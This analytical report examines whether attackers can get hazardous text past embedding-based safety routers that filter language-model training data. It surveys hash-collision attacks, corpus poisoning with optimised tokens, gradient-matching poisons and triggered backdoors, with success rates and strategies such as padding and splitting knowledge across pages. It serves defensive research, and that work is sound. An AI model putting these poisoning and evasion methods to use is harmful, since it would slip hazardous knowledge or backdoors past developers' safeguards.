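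The robust version's hashes are long and don't sort texts into buckets, which limits what a router could gain from them. The first construction only separates strings that are clearly close from strings that are clearly far apart, with no guarantee in between. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) handled an exact threshold using a well-studied hard lattice problem, and *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing* (Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) then showed how short such a hash can be. To decide whether two n-bit strings differ in at most t positions, the hash needs more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose t positions from n. For 1,024-bit strings and a threshold of 100, that is about 468 bits, so a 16-bit code is far too short. The long hashes have to be compared in pairs, for example with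 a list of known hazardous documents.

The encoder is the more serious obstacle. A robust hash guarantees that the distance between two vectors is measured correctly. If an attacker writes a Spanish story whose embedding lies among the English ones, the hash will correctly place it close to English. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) extends robust hashing to straight-line distance for grids of whole numbers, such as the pixels of an image, but it too protects only the distances between its input vectors.

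### Learned hashes for images

In deep hashing, a neural network learns the hash. For an image x, the code is

code = sign(f(x))

where f is a network with one output per bit and the sign turns each output into +1 or −1. Training pushes images of the same kind towards the same code. Search engines then compare codes by Hamming distance, which is very fast. Because f is an ordinary network, an attacker who has a copy can compute how each pixel affects each bit and adjust the pixels in small steps.

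A targeted attack tries to give an image a particular code. In DHTA, an attack from 2020, the attacker computes one code to represent the images of a chosen category, then adjusts the picture until its code is close to that one. An untargeted attack only has to make the search return irrelevant results. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced an untargeted method called the Pharos-guided attack. It computes a "pharos code", the best summary of what the image resembles, and pushes the image's code as far from it as possible. Each bit of the pharos code is the majority value after counting similar images' bits as they are and dissimilar images' bits flipped. If three of four similar photos have +1 and three of four dissimilar ones have −1, the bit is +1.

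No pixel could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The measure was mean average precision, which is high when the top search results are relevant. With 32-bit codes, it fell from 81% to 15% on one collection of Flickr photos, from 77% to 12% on a second collection and from 58% to 9% on a third. The attack took about 0.04 seconds per image. DHTA lowered the score on the first collection less, to 33%, but the score reflects how many of the original matches an attack destroys, not how often a targeted attack reaches its target.

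The best figures on forcing a chosen bucket come from NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021 for finding known images of child sexual abuse on users' devices before upload. It has the design a hashing router would probably have, a neural encoder followed by hyperplanes. The encoder turns an image into 128 numbers, and 96 hyperplanes turn those into a 96-bit code. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted both parts from a Mac for *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021).

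They hashed 20,580 pictures of dogs to use as harmless targets. They then altered 10,000 unrelated photographs, trying to give each one exactly the same hash as a dog picture, with a penalty for visible changes. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photographs, after an average of 1,190 steps. Most of the altered photographs looked almost the same as before, though some had noticeable patches of colour. Holmgren and colleagues describe NeuralHash as essentially intended to be a robust property-preserving hash for similar images, and count its failure among the reasons Apple shelved the system.

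### Hitting one bucket and leaving another

Struppek and colleagues also tried to change each photograph's code to any different code. This worked for all 10,000 photographs and took about five steps on average, roughly 1/220 of the effort of matching a target code. When they restricted the attack to as few pixels as possible, it still worked for 98% of photographs and changed 21.5 pixels on average. Mirroring a picture left to right, which requires no access to the network, changed 29% of the bits in its code.

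The geometry of hyperplanes explains much of the difference. To leave a bucket, an embedding only has to cross the nearest hyperplane. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) defines the bits at risk as those for which

|r · z| ≤ δ

where r and z have length 1 and δ is a small margin. With 16 random hyperplanes and 384 entries, the nearest hyperplane is typically less than 0.2° away. To hit a given bucket, the embedding has to get every bit right. If eight of the 16 bits are wrong at the start, the shortest route is a turn of about 8°, and even with all 16 wrong it is about 12°. For 96 hyperplanes and 128 entries, as in NeuralHash, a similar estimate with half the bits wrong is nearly 40°. Longer codes therefore make it harder to hit a chosen bucket, but they also put more hyperplanes near each embedding, which makes it easier to leave one.

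Someone poisoning training data doesn't need to match the code of one particular text, since any benign bucket will do. But changing one bit may not be enough, because the buckets next to a hazard bucket contain similar texts, and the developer has probably marked many of those buckets as hazardous too. Struppek and colleagues also tested larger changes, and could flip more than half of the bits in the code of every photograph they tried, with little loss of visual quality. Their targeted attack was somewhat easier than hitting one fixed code, because for each photograph they chose the dog picture whose code was already the closest.

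An attacker can sometimes leave a bucket without knowing the hyperplanes. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, attacked a search structure that holds several hash tables and returns a stored item if the query shares a bucket with it in any table. Each table hashes an input by reading a fixed, secret selection of its bits. A router built this way would flag any text that shared a bucket with a known hazardous example. The attacker starts from a query near a stored item and flips random bits until the structure no longer finds the item. Every table that still matched just before the last flip must read the bit that changed. The attacker flips that one bit in the original query, which removes at least one matching table, and repeats this until no table matches and the structure can't find the item, even though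 the query is still close to it.

If a locality-sensitive hash structure misses one nearby query in a million, finding a miss by random guessing takes about a million attempts. The number of queries the attack needs grows with the logarithm of a million, about 20, multiplied by another logarithm that depends on the search distance. The proof assumes that a stored item has no close neighbours and that the attacker sees the answer to every query. Outsiders rarely see a router's answers, so keeping them secret matters more against this attack than the mathematical design of the hash.

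### Poisoning the hash function

In these attacks, the attacker alters the item that should get the wrong code. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, attacked the learned hash function instead, so that a chosen image would get a misleading code without being altered. In the running example, this kind of attack on the router would send a particular Spanish story to the English bucket unaltered, so the attacker wouldn't lose any of the payload to rewording.

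In the main experiments, the attacker knows the type of network but not its parameters, and has obtained 10% or 20% of its training images by querying the search service. The attacker trains a substitute network on those images. Suppose the attacker wants a photo of a dog to retrieve pictures of cars. The attacker computes the gradient that the dog photo would produce if it were labelled "car", then makes faint changes to some real car pictures until their average gradient matches that one in direction and size. The altered pictures still look like cars and are correctly labelled, but training on them changes the network much as training on a mislabelled dog photo would.

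When the attacker had stolen 10% of the training images, the attack worked in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset and hashing method. Without the attack, the same outcome occurred in less than 2% of cases. One dataset contained 65 poisoned images (0.05% of its training images) and the other contained 100 (0.25%). Search quality for other images changed by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

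In some respects, these results make the attack look stronger than it is. It counted as a success if more than 30% of the top 40 search results belonged to the target category, which is much easier than producing an exact code. When the attacker didn't know the type of network, the success rate ranged from 16% to 88%. The highest rates came from networks of a type the attacker had included in the substitute, and two types that were not included gave 16% to 36%. Each set of poisons was also made for one chosen image. An attacker who wanted to misroute hundreds of different documents might need a separate set for each, all of them in the router's training data. Random hyperplanes have no training data to poison, so in a design like NeuralHash only the encoder would be vulnerable to poisoning.

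### From pixels to text

The image results don't transfer directly to text, because a pixel can change by an amount too small to see, while the smallest possible change to text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Gradients only suggest which replacement might help, so the attacker has to search among discrete options.

On the other hand, attackers limit visible changes to deceive human viewers, and people may never read a given page of training data. The attacker can leave the hazardous passage unchanged and add other text until the embedding of the whole page moves.

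Zhang and colleagues did almost this to semantic caches. They appended a string of tokens to a malicious prompt, then adjusted the string over at most 1,000 search steps to bring the prompt's embedding close to that of another user's harmless question, with a penalty for unnatural text. If the cache stored the answer to the malicious prompt, the other user would get that answer. They tested one cache that compares embeddings by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.8, and another that uses random hyperplanes. For the second, they replaced the abrupt sign function with a smooth curve during the search so that they could use gradients to find which way to move each bit.

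| Method | Hits, cosine cache | Hits, hyperplane cache |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% |
| Genetic search | 36.2% | 34.0% |
| Search with a substitute encoder | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Search tested directly on the target | 86.9% | 85.8% |

The hyperplanes gave almost no extra protection. Between 77% and 83% of the harmless questions received an answer that followed the malicious instructions. Hit rates on commercial caches from Amazon and Microsoft were between 78% and 88%.

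This is the closest published evidence on whether text can reach a chosen bucket. In one respect the task was harder than a poisoner's, because each prompt had to match a particular question. But a prompt is short, so a few added tokens can move its embedding a long way. A web page of several thousand words would probably need far more added text. Also, a chatbot can understand an instruction despite the clutter after it, but that is weak evidence about what a model would learn from training on such a text.

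The attackers could also tell from the response time whether the cache had reused an answer, and the version with a substitute encoder kept searching if its candidate failed on the real cache. Someone who plants web pages gets no such feedback, so they depend on strings that transfer from one encoder to another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four public encoders and found hit rates of 92% to 94% when the attacker's encoder was the same as the cache's, and 50% to 87% when it was different. A poisoner can tolerate failures at that rate by submitting many documents, but each failure puts an odd-looking document in the hazard bucket, where the developer may notice it.

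## Moving a text's embedding: results from dense retrieval

The attack on semantic caches changed the embeddings of short prompts. Researchers have tested the same idea on search engines at a much larger scale, usually to push planted text to the top of the results. Their work is the best evidence on whether hazardous text can be routed as benign, which is the first condition for a successful attack on a router that sorts texts by embedding.

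### Searching by embedding

In dense retrieval, an encoder computes an embedding for every passage in a collection in advance. When a user enters a query, the system embeds the query as well and returns the passages with the highest scores, often the top 10 or 20. Some systems score by cosine similarity. Others use the inner product, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors:

score = E(query) · E(passage) = |E(query)| |E(passage)| cos θ

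For a query at (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores 24 and a passage at (4, −3) scores 0.

Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the collection so that the search returns them for queries of the attacker's choice. The encoder doesn't change and no model trains on the passages, so despite its name this is closer to what NIST calls evasion. The attacker collects sample queries and looks for the passage a that maximises the average score:

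average of E(q) · E(a) over the sample queries = (average of E(q)) · E(a)

Because the inner product is linear, the average of a text's inner products with the query embeddings equals its inner product with their average. The attacker can therefore aim at a single vector, the average query embedding. Someone attacking a router would aim at the middle of a benign bucket instead.

HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking text classifiers, makes the search over tokens manageable. The encoder represents each token as a vector, and the gradient at one position in the passage predicts how the score would respond to a different token there:

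predicted change = (new token's vector − old token's vector) · gradient

With a gradient of (2, −1), replacing a token at (1, 1) with one at (2, 0) has a predicted effect of (1, −1) · (2, −1) = 3. The attacker can rank the whole vocabulary this way with little computation. The prediction is approximate, so the attacker then computes the true score for the top-ranked tokens, keeps the best one if it improves the score, and repeats the process at another position.

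### The first results and a reproduction

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used this method to produce a 50-token passage for each cluster of similar queries. They then tested the passages on new queries and counted a success whenever at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

An attack using a single passage succeeded on at least 75% of queries against Contriever, an encoder trained without labelled questions. Supervised encoders, which learn from questions paired with matching passages, were harder to attack. But with 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every encoder in that test.

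These passages were gibberish. In a variant closer to data poisoning, the researchers fixed a sentence about a conspiracy theory at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest. The attack's success rate against Contriever fell from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the main experiment. With 50 passages and questions about Wikipedia, the success rates were:

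| Encoder | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms (with supervised training) | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR-mul | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR-nq | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| ANCE | 34.3% | 34.5% |

Most of the results replicated. The largest discrepancies were for Contriever-ms. On a second set of questions, 50 passages succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with the 34.9% originally reported. On the Wikipedia questions, a single passage succeeded 48.4% of the time, compared with 0.5%, which the researchers suspect was a typing error. They used at most 50 passages in this comparison, so the 50% success rate against supervised encoders is still supported only by the original experiment.

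They also tested the attack without sample queries, targeting clusters of passages from the collection instead. Planted passages making up 0.01% of a collection still succeeded on over 80% of queries against both versions of Contriever, but the attack had very little effect on DPR-nq, DPR-mul and the newer Dragon+.

Vector length explains part of the difference. Contriever scores passages by inner product, and the planted passages had embeddings about five times as long as ordinary ones (8.5 compared with 1.7). In the toy example, a passage at (12, 0) scores 36 for the query at (3, 4) and beats the passage at (4, 3), whose direction is much closer to the query's. A router that uses cosine similarity or hyperplanes ignores length, so the Contriever results exaggerate the threat to it.

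In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) adjusted token vectors instead of searching over tokens. They trained a network to turn an encoder's token vectors back into text, then changed the vectors of a target passage so that its overall embedding stayed nearly the same while its words changed as much as possible. This took about two minutes per passage.

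The resulting text is harder to detect by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. On one set of test queries, the new passages averaged a perplexity of 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip's. They reached the top 10 results less often than HotFlip's (43% compared with 68%) but the top 50 about as often.

The passages were still nonsense because the imagined attacker wanted to waste the time of people who read the results. For routing, the experiment mainly shows that two texts with few words in common can have nearly the same embedding.

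### Carrying a readable message

Attacks that preserve a message are more relevant here, because someone poisoning training data wants the model to learn something specific from the text. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, left the attacker's message intact and added 100 optimised tokens after it. Their method, GASLITE, improves on HotFlip by changing several tokens per step and by checking that the tokens stay the same when converted to text and back, since an attacker publishes text, not tokens.

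In the simplest test, each passage had one target query. GASLITE's passage came first in the results for all 50 queries on all nine encoders. For MiniLM, a small and very popular encoder that ranks by cosine similarity, these were the average similarities between passage and query:

| Passage | Cosine similarity | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|
| Message alone | 0.016 | 89° |
| Message and copied queries | 0.618 | 52° |
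| Message and HotFlip-style tokens | 0.959 | 16° |
| Message and GASLITE tokens | 0.974 | 13° |

The embedding began 89° from the query and ended 13° from it, so the added tokens turned it by at least roughly 76°. That turn is enough to move a text out of almost any hazard bucket. With the 16-bit hyperplane hash from the previous section, two texts 13° apart share a bucket about 30% of the time, and a poisoner can use any benign bucket.

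The second row may matter more in practice, because copying the query into the passage requires no knowledge of the encoder and still moved the embedding by at least 37°. A poisoner could do something similar by surrounding hazardous text with ordinary text on a harmless subject.

Attacks succeeded less often when the targets were more varied. Ten attack passages among 8.8 million reached the top 10 for most queries about a single concept, such as Harry Potter, on most encoders. When the queries covered all subjects, 100 attack passages reached the top 10 for only 5% to 20% of queries on most encoders. A poisoner can target a single benign region, so the test with one query per passage is more relevant to routing.

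The added tokens don't have to be gibberish. When Ben-Tov and Sharif also rewarded low perplexity, the attack kept most of its success even when a filter screened for unnatural text. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) also optimizes for readability, because a separate block of strange text is easy to spot.

The passages also often worked in OpenWebUI, a real chat program that splits documents into chunks before embedding them. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten passages that they had made for another collection into the text of the seven Harry Potter books, then loaded the text into the program. For 65% of questions about Harry Potter, the program's top three chunks included one with the attackers' message, compared with 5% when the researchers inserted the message without the added tokens.

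### Newer encoders

Many current encoders derive from large language models, and some are much harder to attack. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked eight encoders with HotFlip, using full access to each encoder and 50 passages per collection. The attack succeeded on 89% to 99% of queries against Contriever, but on only 0% to 44% against the six encoders based on language models. It never succeeded against GTE, one of those six.

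HotFlip's success rate against a Qwen3 encoder was between 0.3% and 11%, depending on the collection. These low rates may reflect HotFlip's limits as much as the encoder's resistance. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on the smallest Qwen3 encoder, and when each passage targeted one query, it reached the top 10 every time. HotFlip's task was harder, because each passage had to suit a whole cluster of queries. Its low success rates therefore don't rule out moving a text's embedding across a router's boundary.

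An attacker doesn't need the encoder's parameters if they can submit text and see its embedding. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) attacked a commercial OpenAI encoder this way, and ten planted passages reached the top 10 results for most new queries about the targeted subject.

### Transfer to an unknown encoder

If the attacker can't query the router's encoder, they can prepare text on a different encoder and hope it works on the router's too. Published results range from almost complete failure to almost complete success.

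HotFlip passages optimized against one encoder almost never work on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar encoders and zero between different families, and the 2025 reproduction found rates that were mostly zero. In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, passages transferred between any two of the eight encoders succeeded on less than 1% of queries. They note that an attacker who first trained a faithful copy of the target encoder might do far better.

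*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that short strings optimised on OpenAI's embeddings also worked on eight other encoders. The search found the planted text 74% of the time on average across those eight, and more than 60% of the time on every one except Contriever. For most encoders, a string optimised for the start of a text also worked more than half the time in other positions.

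Fluent text transferred best. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *VerTox*, trained small language models to write misleading passages. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewarded a passage for scoring well with a stand-in encoder and for contradicting the facts in a genuine passage. It penalised copying the query. The finished passages had near-perfect success rates against several search models that had played no part in training, including a commercial one from Cohere. (The main measure was lenient, since a planted passage only had to outrank the lowest-ranked relevant one.)

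Simple insertions also transfer between models to some extent. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), an encoder and a reranker (a model that scores a query and a passage together) wrongly rated many of the same passages as relevant when they contained an inserted query or keywords. GPT-4o, used as a relevance judge, rarely made this error.

A plausible explanation is that gibberish exploits the quirks of one encoder, whereas fluent text exploits the tendency of most encoders to place texts on the same subject close together. This limits what VerTox shows about routing, because its passages change the facts but stay on the subject of the query, so their embeddings are correctly placed near it. A poisoner needs text that teaches one subject but has the embedding of another, which is harder to transfer between encoders.

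Transfer probably also depends on how precisely an attack must place a text's embedding. In most of the tests with near-zero transfer, a planted passage had to outrank almost all of millions of others. Attacks on the semantic caches in the previous section often transferred, and those caches only required a text's similarity to pass a threshold. A router's boundary is more like that threshold than like a ranking.

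### Forged profiles in federated search

Routing also occurs in federated retrieval, where several organisations keep their documents private and a central server sends each query to the organisations most likely to have an answer. Each organisation describes its collection with a profile, such as the average embedding of its documents. Mu's *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* studies organisations that forge this profile to attract queries.

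The attacker averaged the embeddings of 100 documents on the target subject and submitted the result as its profile. In a network of 20 members that each specialised in one subject, one attacker was the server's first choice for 16% to 27% of queries on the target subject. When the server chose three members per query, the attacker was among them 70% to 91% of the time. The attack was easier when honest members' collections mixed several subjects, because averaging over those subjects blurs the members' profiles. In one comparison, the attacker was the first choice for 80% of physics queries when honest members had mixed collections and 31% when they were specialised.

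A server that used a small trained network instead of cosine similarity was harder to fool, and ranked one attacker first for only 2.3% of queries. However, Mu attacked it with the same kind of averaged profile, without optimising it to fool the network, so a stronger attack might do better.

The attack works because the server never checks a profile against the documents it represents. In content-based routing, the router computes the embedding from the training text, so a poisoner can't submit an embedding that doesn't match the text. Mu's results apply more directly to developers who route a whole collection by its supplier's description, or by an embedding of a summary or sample.

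### Why routing is easier, and why it is harder

A planted passage is ranked against every genuine passage on the same subject, whereas a router sorts each text on its own. A text 40° from the centre of a benign bucket might never appear in search results but could still be routed as benign. The poisoner can also aim for the nearest benign region, for example by making hazardous virology resemble ordinary virology rather than a recipe.

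*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) tests a similar task, in which a gate screens documents before they enter a search index. HotFlip text reached an average similarity of only 0.771 to its target, an angle of about 40°, but got past the gate 67% of the time. Fluent documents that combined the wording of a query with a false claim passed equally often. The gate screened for poisoned documents rather than for a hazardous subject, so the 67% is only a rough guide to how much a router would miss.

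Developers can make the boundary harder to cross by setting a threshold as strict as the one O'Brien and colleagues used. A text that looked only mostly harmless would then not pass, but more harmless texts would be flagged by mistake.

Success rates for search are also measured per query rather than per passage. An attack with 500 passages succeeds on a query if any one of them appears in the results. In data poisoning, each document has to be routed as benign on its own, so a payload that takes thousands of documents to teach needs a high success rate per document.

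The greatest difference is in the text itself. An attacker on a search engine can fill a passage with gibberish, or add a sentence or two that a person will read once. A poison also has to teach, and the more text its lesson needs, the less effect any addition has on the embedding. *SentAttack* (2026) uses a simple approximation for two texts u and v joined together:

E(u followed by v) ≈ α × E(u) + (1 − α) × E(v)

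Here α is the share of the words that belong to u. Suppose the Spanish story is at (3, 4), English text is at (4, −3), and the router puts everything with a similarity of at least 0.7 to (3, 4) into the hazard bucket. A page with equal amounts of both is at (3.5, 0.5). Its similarity to (3, 4) is 0.71, so it still goes into the hazard bucket. A page with slightly more English than Spanish goes into the benign bucket.

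If 100 added tokens have an embedding of the same length as the original text's and at right angles to it, then by the same rule they turn the embedding of a 20-token message by about 79°, but that of a 2,000-token lesson by only about 3°. Optimised tokens may well have more influence than their number suggests, since the attacker selects them for their effect. Even so, results for a short message can't be assumed to hold for a long lesson.

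Padding avoids the length problem when the router embeds a whole page at once. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes a related attack on chatbots that search a document collection, in which each planted document merges a benign chunk with an adversarial one. Without a defence, the planted documents made up over 92% of what the search retrieved. But with 25 per query, they formed a dense cluster, and a defence based on clustering removed about half of them.

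Splitting pages into chunks makes padding much less useful. If the router flags a page whenever any chunk looks hazardous, as O'Brien and colleagues' classifier did, harmless text elsewhere on the page doesn't help, so the poisoner has to disguise every chunk that contains part of the lesson. In the toy example, that would leave less than half of each such chunk for Spanish.

The effect of an insertion also depends on pooling, the step that turns the token vectors into one embedding. Some encoders average the vectors, which dilutes an insertion roughly as the formula predicts. Encoders based on language models often use only the last token's vector, which reflects everything before it. Text near the end might therefore have more influence, although most encoders tested in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* were not very sensitive to position.

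### What each level of access allows

An attacker with full access to an embedding-based router can almost certainly get a short hazardous text routed as benign, and probably a long page too if the router embeds it whole. There is much weaker evidence that this would work for a long lesson that the router checks chunk by chunk. The attacker could check every chunk before publishing the lesson, but might have to give up much of its content to make them all pass.

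An attacker who has a copy of the encoder but doesn't know where the router's buckets end can do nearly as well as one who knows both. The attacker can aim for the middle of a large group of obviously harmless texts, which almost any router would treat as benign. For optimised tokens to work reliably, the copy has to be of the router's encoder or one close to it.

Having only query access slows the attack by an amount that depends on what the router returns. The attack on OpenAI's encoder used the full embedding of each draft, so the attacker could tell whether a small change had helped. A router that returns only "benign" or "hazardous" gives no such feedback until a draft crosses the boundary.

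For an attacker without any access, gibberish optimised on another encoder is unlikely to work, and mixing hazardous content with ordinary writing on a harmless subject is more promising. Some of these mixed documents would probably be routed as benign, but no experiment on search engines has measured how often this would happen, and the attacker would not find out which ones had succeeded.

Moving a text's embedding doesn't help against a router that doesn't use embeddings. When Zhong and colleagues tested their passages on BM25, a standard word-matching search method, the passages didn't fool it on any of the queries. A keyword list would also still catch every listed term in a page with a benign embedding, so the attacker would have to remove those terms too.

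## Whether text that looks benign can teach something hazardous

An attacker gains nothing by getting a text routed as benign if disguising the text stops it from teaching the model anything hazardous. If the router sorts texts by their embeddings, the attacker needs texts with nearly the same embeddings as harmless texts but different gradients, because the model learns from the gradients.

### Equal embeddings, different gradients

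A toy example with two features shows how this can happen. The first feature measures how much a text is about the weather. The second measures how formal its wording is, with negative values for informal wording. The encoder's output is just the first feature. The learner uses both to predict how cheerful the next sentence will be:

prediction = w₁ × weather + w₂ × formality

If the loss is ½ × (prediction − truth)², the gradient is the error (prediction − truth) times each feature. With starting weights of w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0, three weather reports give:

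| Wording | Weather | Formality | True cheerfulness | Embedding | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (−0.5, 0) |
| Formal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (−0.5, −1) |
| Informal | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, −1) |

All three have the same embedding, so the router can't tell them apart. The neutral report changes only w₁. One training step on the other two, with an average gradient of (0, −1) and a learning rate of 0.1, leaves w₁ at 0.5 and raises w₂ to 0.1. The model has learned that formal wording predicts cheerfulness, and this affects its predictions for texts on any subject. For a formal text unrelated to the weather, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.2.

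Real encoders also discard a lot of information, and an embedding has far fewer entries than a gradient. The low correlation that Sridharan and colleagues found between the two kinds of similarity suggests that encoders often discard information that affects the gradient. But the toy encoder missed a difference in style, and encoders record a text's subject best. The attack on a safety router depends on whether text can also teach something hazardous through the information an encoder discards.

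### Gradient matching in images

Researchers first exploited this gap with images. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters some training images so slightly that their labels are still correct, yet the trained network misclassifies a different image, the target. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made a poison p from an ordinary image b, such as a dog, and a target t, such as a fish, by minimising

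|f(p) − f(t)|² + β × |p − b|²

Here f(p) is the poison's embedding, the network's internal representation of it just before the final layer, and β sets how closely the poison must resemble the dog. The resulting image looks like a dog but has nearly the same embedding as the fish. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, adding one poison to 1,800 ordinary images made the network misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials. When they retrained every layer, the early layers changed so that the poison's embedding moved back among those of the ordinary images. The attack then succeeded at most 60% of the time, even with about 50 poisons.

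This attack would not evade a router that used the same encoder. The poison looks benign to a person, but its embedding is close to the target's, so the router would put the two in the same bucket.

Gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Witches' Brew*, comes closer to what an attacker on a router needs. The attack on learned hash functions described earlier used the same idea, altering correctly labelled images so that their gradient imitates that of a mislabelled one. The quantity to minimise is

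1 − cos(gradient of the mislabelled target, sum of the poisons' gradients)

The formal and informal weather reports are a small example of this. Neither report's gradient is exactly (0, −1), but the sum of the two gradients points in that direction.

The attack worked on networks trained from scratch. In ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 produced the intended mistake 80% of the time. The poisons' embeddings were spread out like those of clean images, so filters that looked for outliers did little better than guessing. So an image can have an ordinary embedding and still produce a harmful gradient. The poisons transferred unevenly between types of network. On one benchmark, poisons made for one type succeeded 45% of the time on that type, 36% on a similar one and 8% on a third.

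Attack success also varies widely between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to attack 100 photographs of planes, trying each of nine wrong labels. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in every trial for 59% of the combinations of photograph and label, but in less than 40% of trials for 17% of them. The hardest targets were photographs that a network trained on clean data had classified correctly most consistently during training. The attack succeeded on these 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the photographs classified correctly least consistently. This pattern did not hold reliably on a second dataset with few images per class.

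This matters little to an attacker who can choose an easy target, but a lot to one who needs many particular answers. Hazardous knowledge consists of many such answers, and if ten attacks each succeeded 79% of the time, independently, all ten would succeed only about 9% of the time. But a model that has learned no virology has few confident predictions about it to overturn, so the hardest kind of target may be rare.

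### Must a text state what it teaches?

The main objection to the attack is that any text that teaches virology will have the embedding of a virology text, so the router will catch it. This assumes that a language model learns a fact by assigning higher probability to the words that express it, which means some training text has to contain those words. It also assumes that a good encoder represents what a text states.

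In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) adapted gradient matching to text so that a dataset's owner could prove that someone had trained a model on it. They picked a secret prompt and a secret response, both meaningless strings of tokens, and kept them out of the training data. They then searched for other token sequences whose gradient matched the gradient of the secret. Tokens can't change gradually, so the search adjusted the probability of every possible token at each position and drew the final sequence from those probabilities. They mixed these sequences into ordinary text and trained new models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on it from scratch.

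The models learned secrets that no training text contained. In one test, a 360-million-parameter model had to learn four one-token responses from poisons that made up 0.003% of its training tokens. The correct tokens ranked so high among its predictions that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 100 trillion.

But this is a very inefficient way to teach. The model trained on 5 billion tokens, so the attack used about 150,000 tokens of poison to teach four tokens of content. At that rate, teaching a 500-token page would take almost 19 million tokens of poison, although the researchers were not looking for the minimum. Their test was also lenient. It only required the right token to be among the model's top 20 predictions, and a user who doesn't know the secret could not pick it out of that list. The search optimized the poisons only to match gradients, not to be readable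 prose or have a benign embedding.

Infusion, a related attack described in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), looks weaker still. It edits existing training examples according to their estimated influence on the model. It changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects in language models faded with longer training.

The first part of the objection therefore holds in practice for knowledge of any useful size. The second part is more doubtful, because an encoder may fail to detect a hazardous statement when most of the surrounding text is about something else, or when the statement is split across several texts.

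### Hazardous passages in long documents

Shilov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that unwanted content often sits inside otherwise benign documents. Such documents create a gap between embedding and gradient even when no one has optimised the text to do so, because an embedding behaves roughly like an average over the text, whereas a gradient is a sum with a term for each token. A passage therefore contributes about as much to training within a long page as it would alone.

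In the earlier padding example, a page with slightly more English than Spanish went into the benign bucket, but the model would still train on every Spanish word. The objection fails if the router embeds whole pages, because the embedding reflects what the page is mostly about, while the model learns the rest as well.

An experiment on Wikipedia roughly shows how much a model learns this way without an attacker. Shilov and colleagues trained one model without any articles classified as biology, and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then retrained each on biology until it matched an unfiltered model. The first needed 85 million tokens of biology text and the second 92 million. The difference suggests that the articles on those other three subjects had taught the first model some biology, but not much. The second model had also seen less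 text overall, which may explain part of the gap. An attacker could put far more biology into an article on another subject than Wikipedia's editors do.

Checking pages in chunks closes most of this gap, because it forces the attacker to spread the passage thinly.

### Knowledge spread over many pieces

A fact can be split across several pages so that no single page reveals it. Spanish can't be hidden this way, because even a short Spanish sentence is recognisable. Suppose one page gives a key's location as under the oldest tree in a certain park, and a botany page identifies that tree as the oak by the north gate. The pages reveal that the key is under the oak only when combined. Each is harmless on its own, so a router would be right to treat both as benign, and a better encoder wouldn't help.

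The attacker then depends on the model to combine the pieces. Each piece must also be harmless on its own, which limits what an attacker can divide up this way. Most parts of a technical subject share its vocabulary, so many pieces would still have embeddings close to the hazard bucket. If the pieces are harmless and already public, the model will probably learn them from ordinary sources anyway. The attacker adds something only by supplying pieces that aren't public or by making the connections between pieces easier to learn.

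Models do sometimes combine scattered hints. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which training on apparently innocuous facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona. But the model had presumably learned a great deal about Hitler already, so the facts only had to point to him. It is harder for a model to combine hints into something it hasn't already learned. If routing has kept a subject out of the retained parameters, the model may have little knowledge of that subject for hints to draw on.

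### Triggered behaviours

The objection fails when the payload is a behaviour that involves no hazardous subject matter. The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues are the clearest example. In the main experiment, each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. A set of 250 such documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, was enough to implant the backdoor. Across 72 training runs on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text, success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

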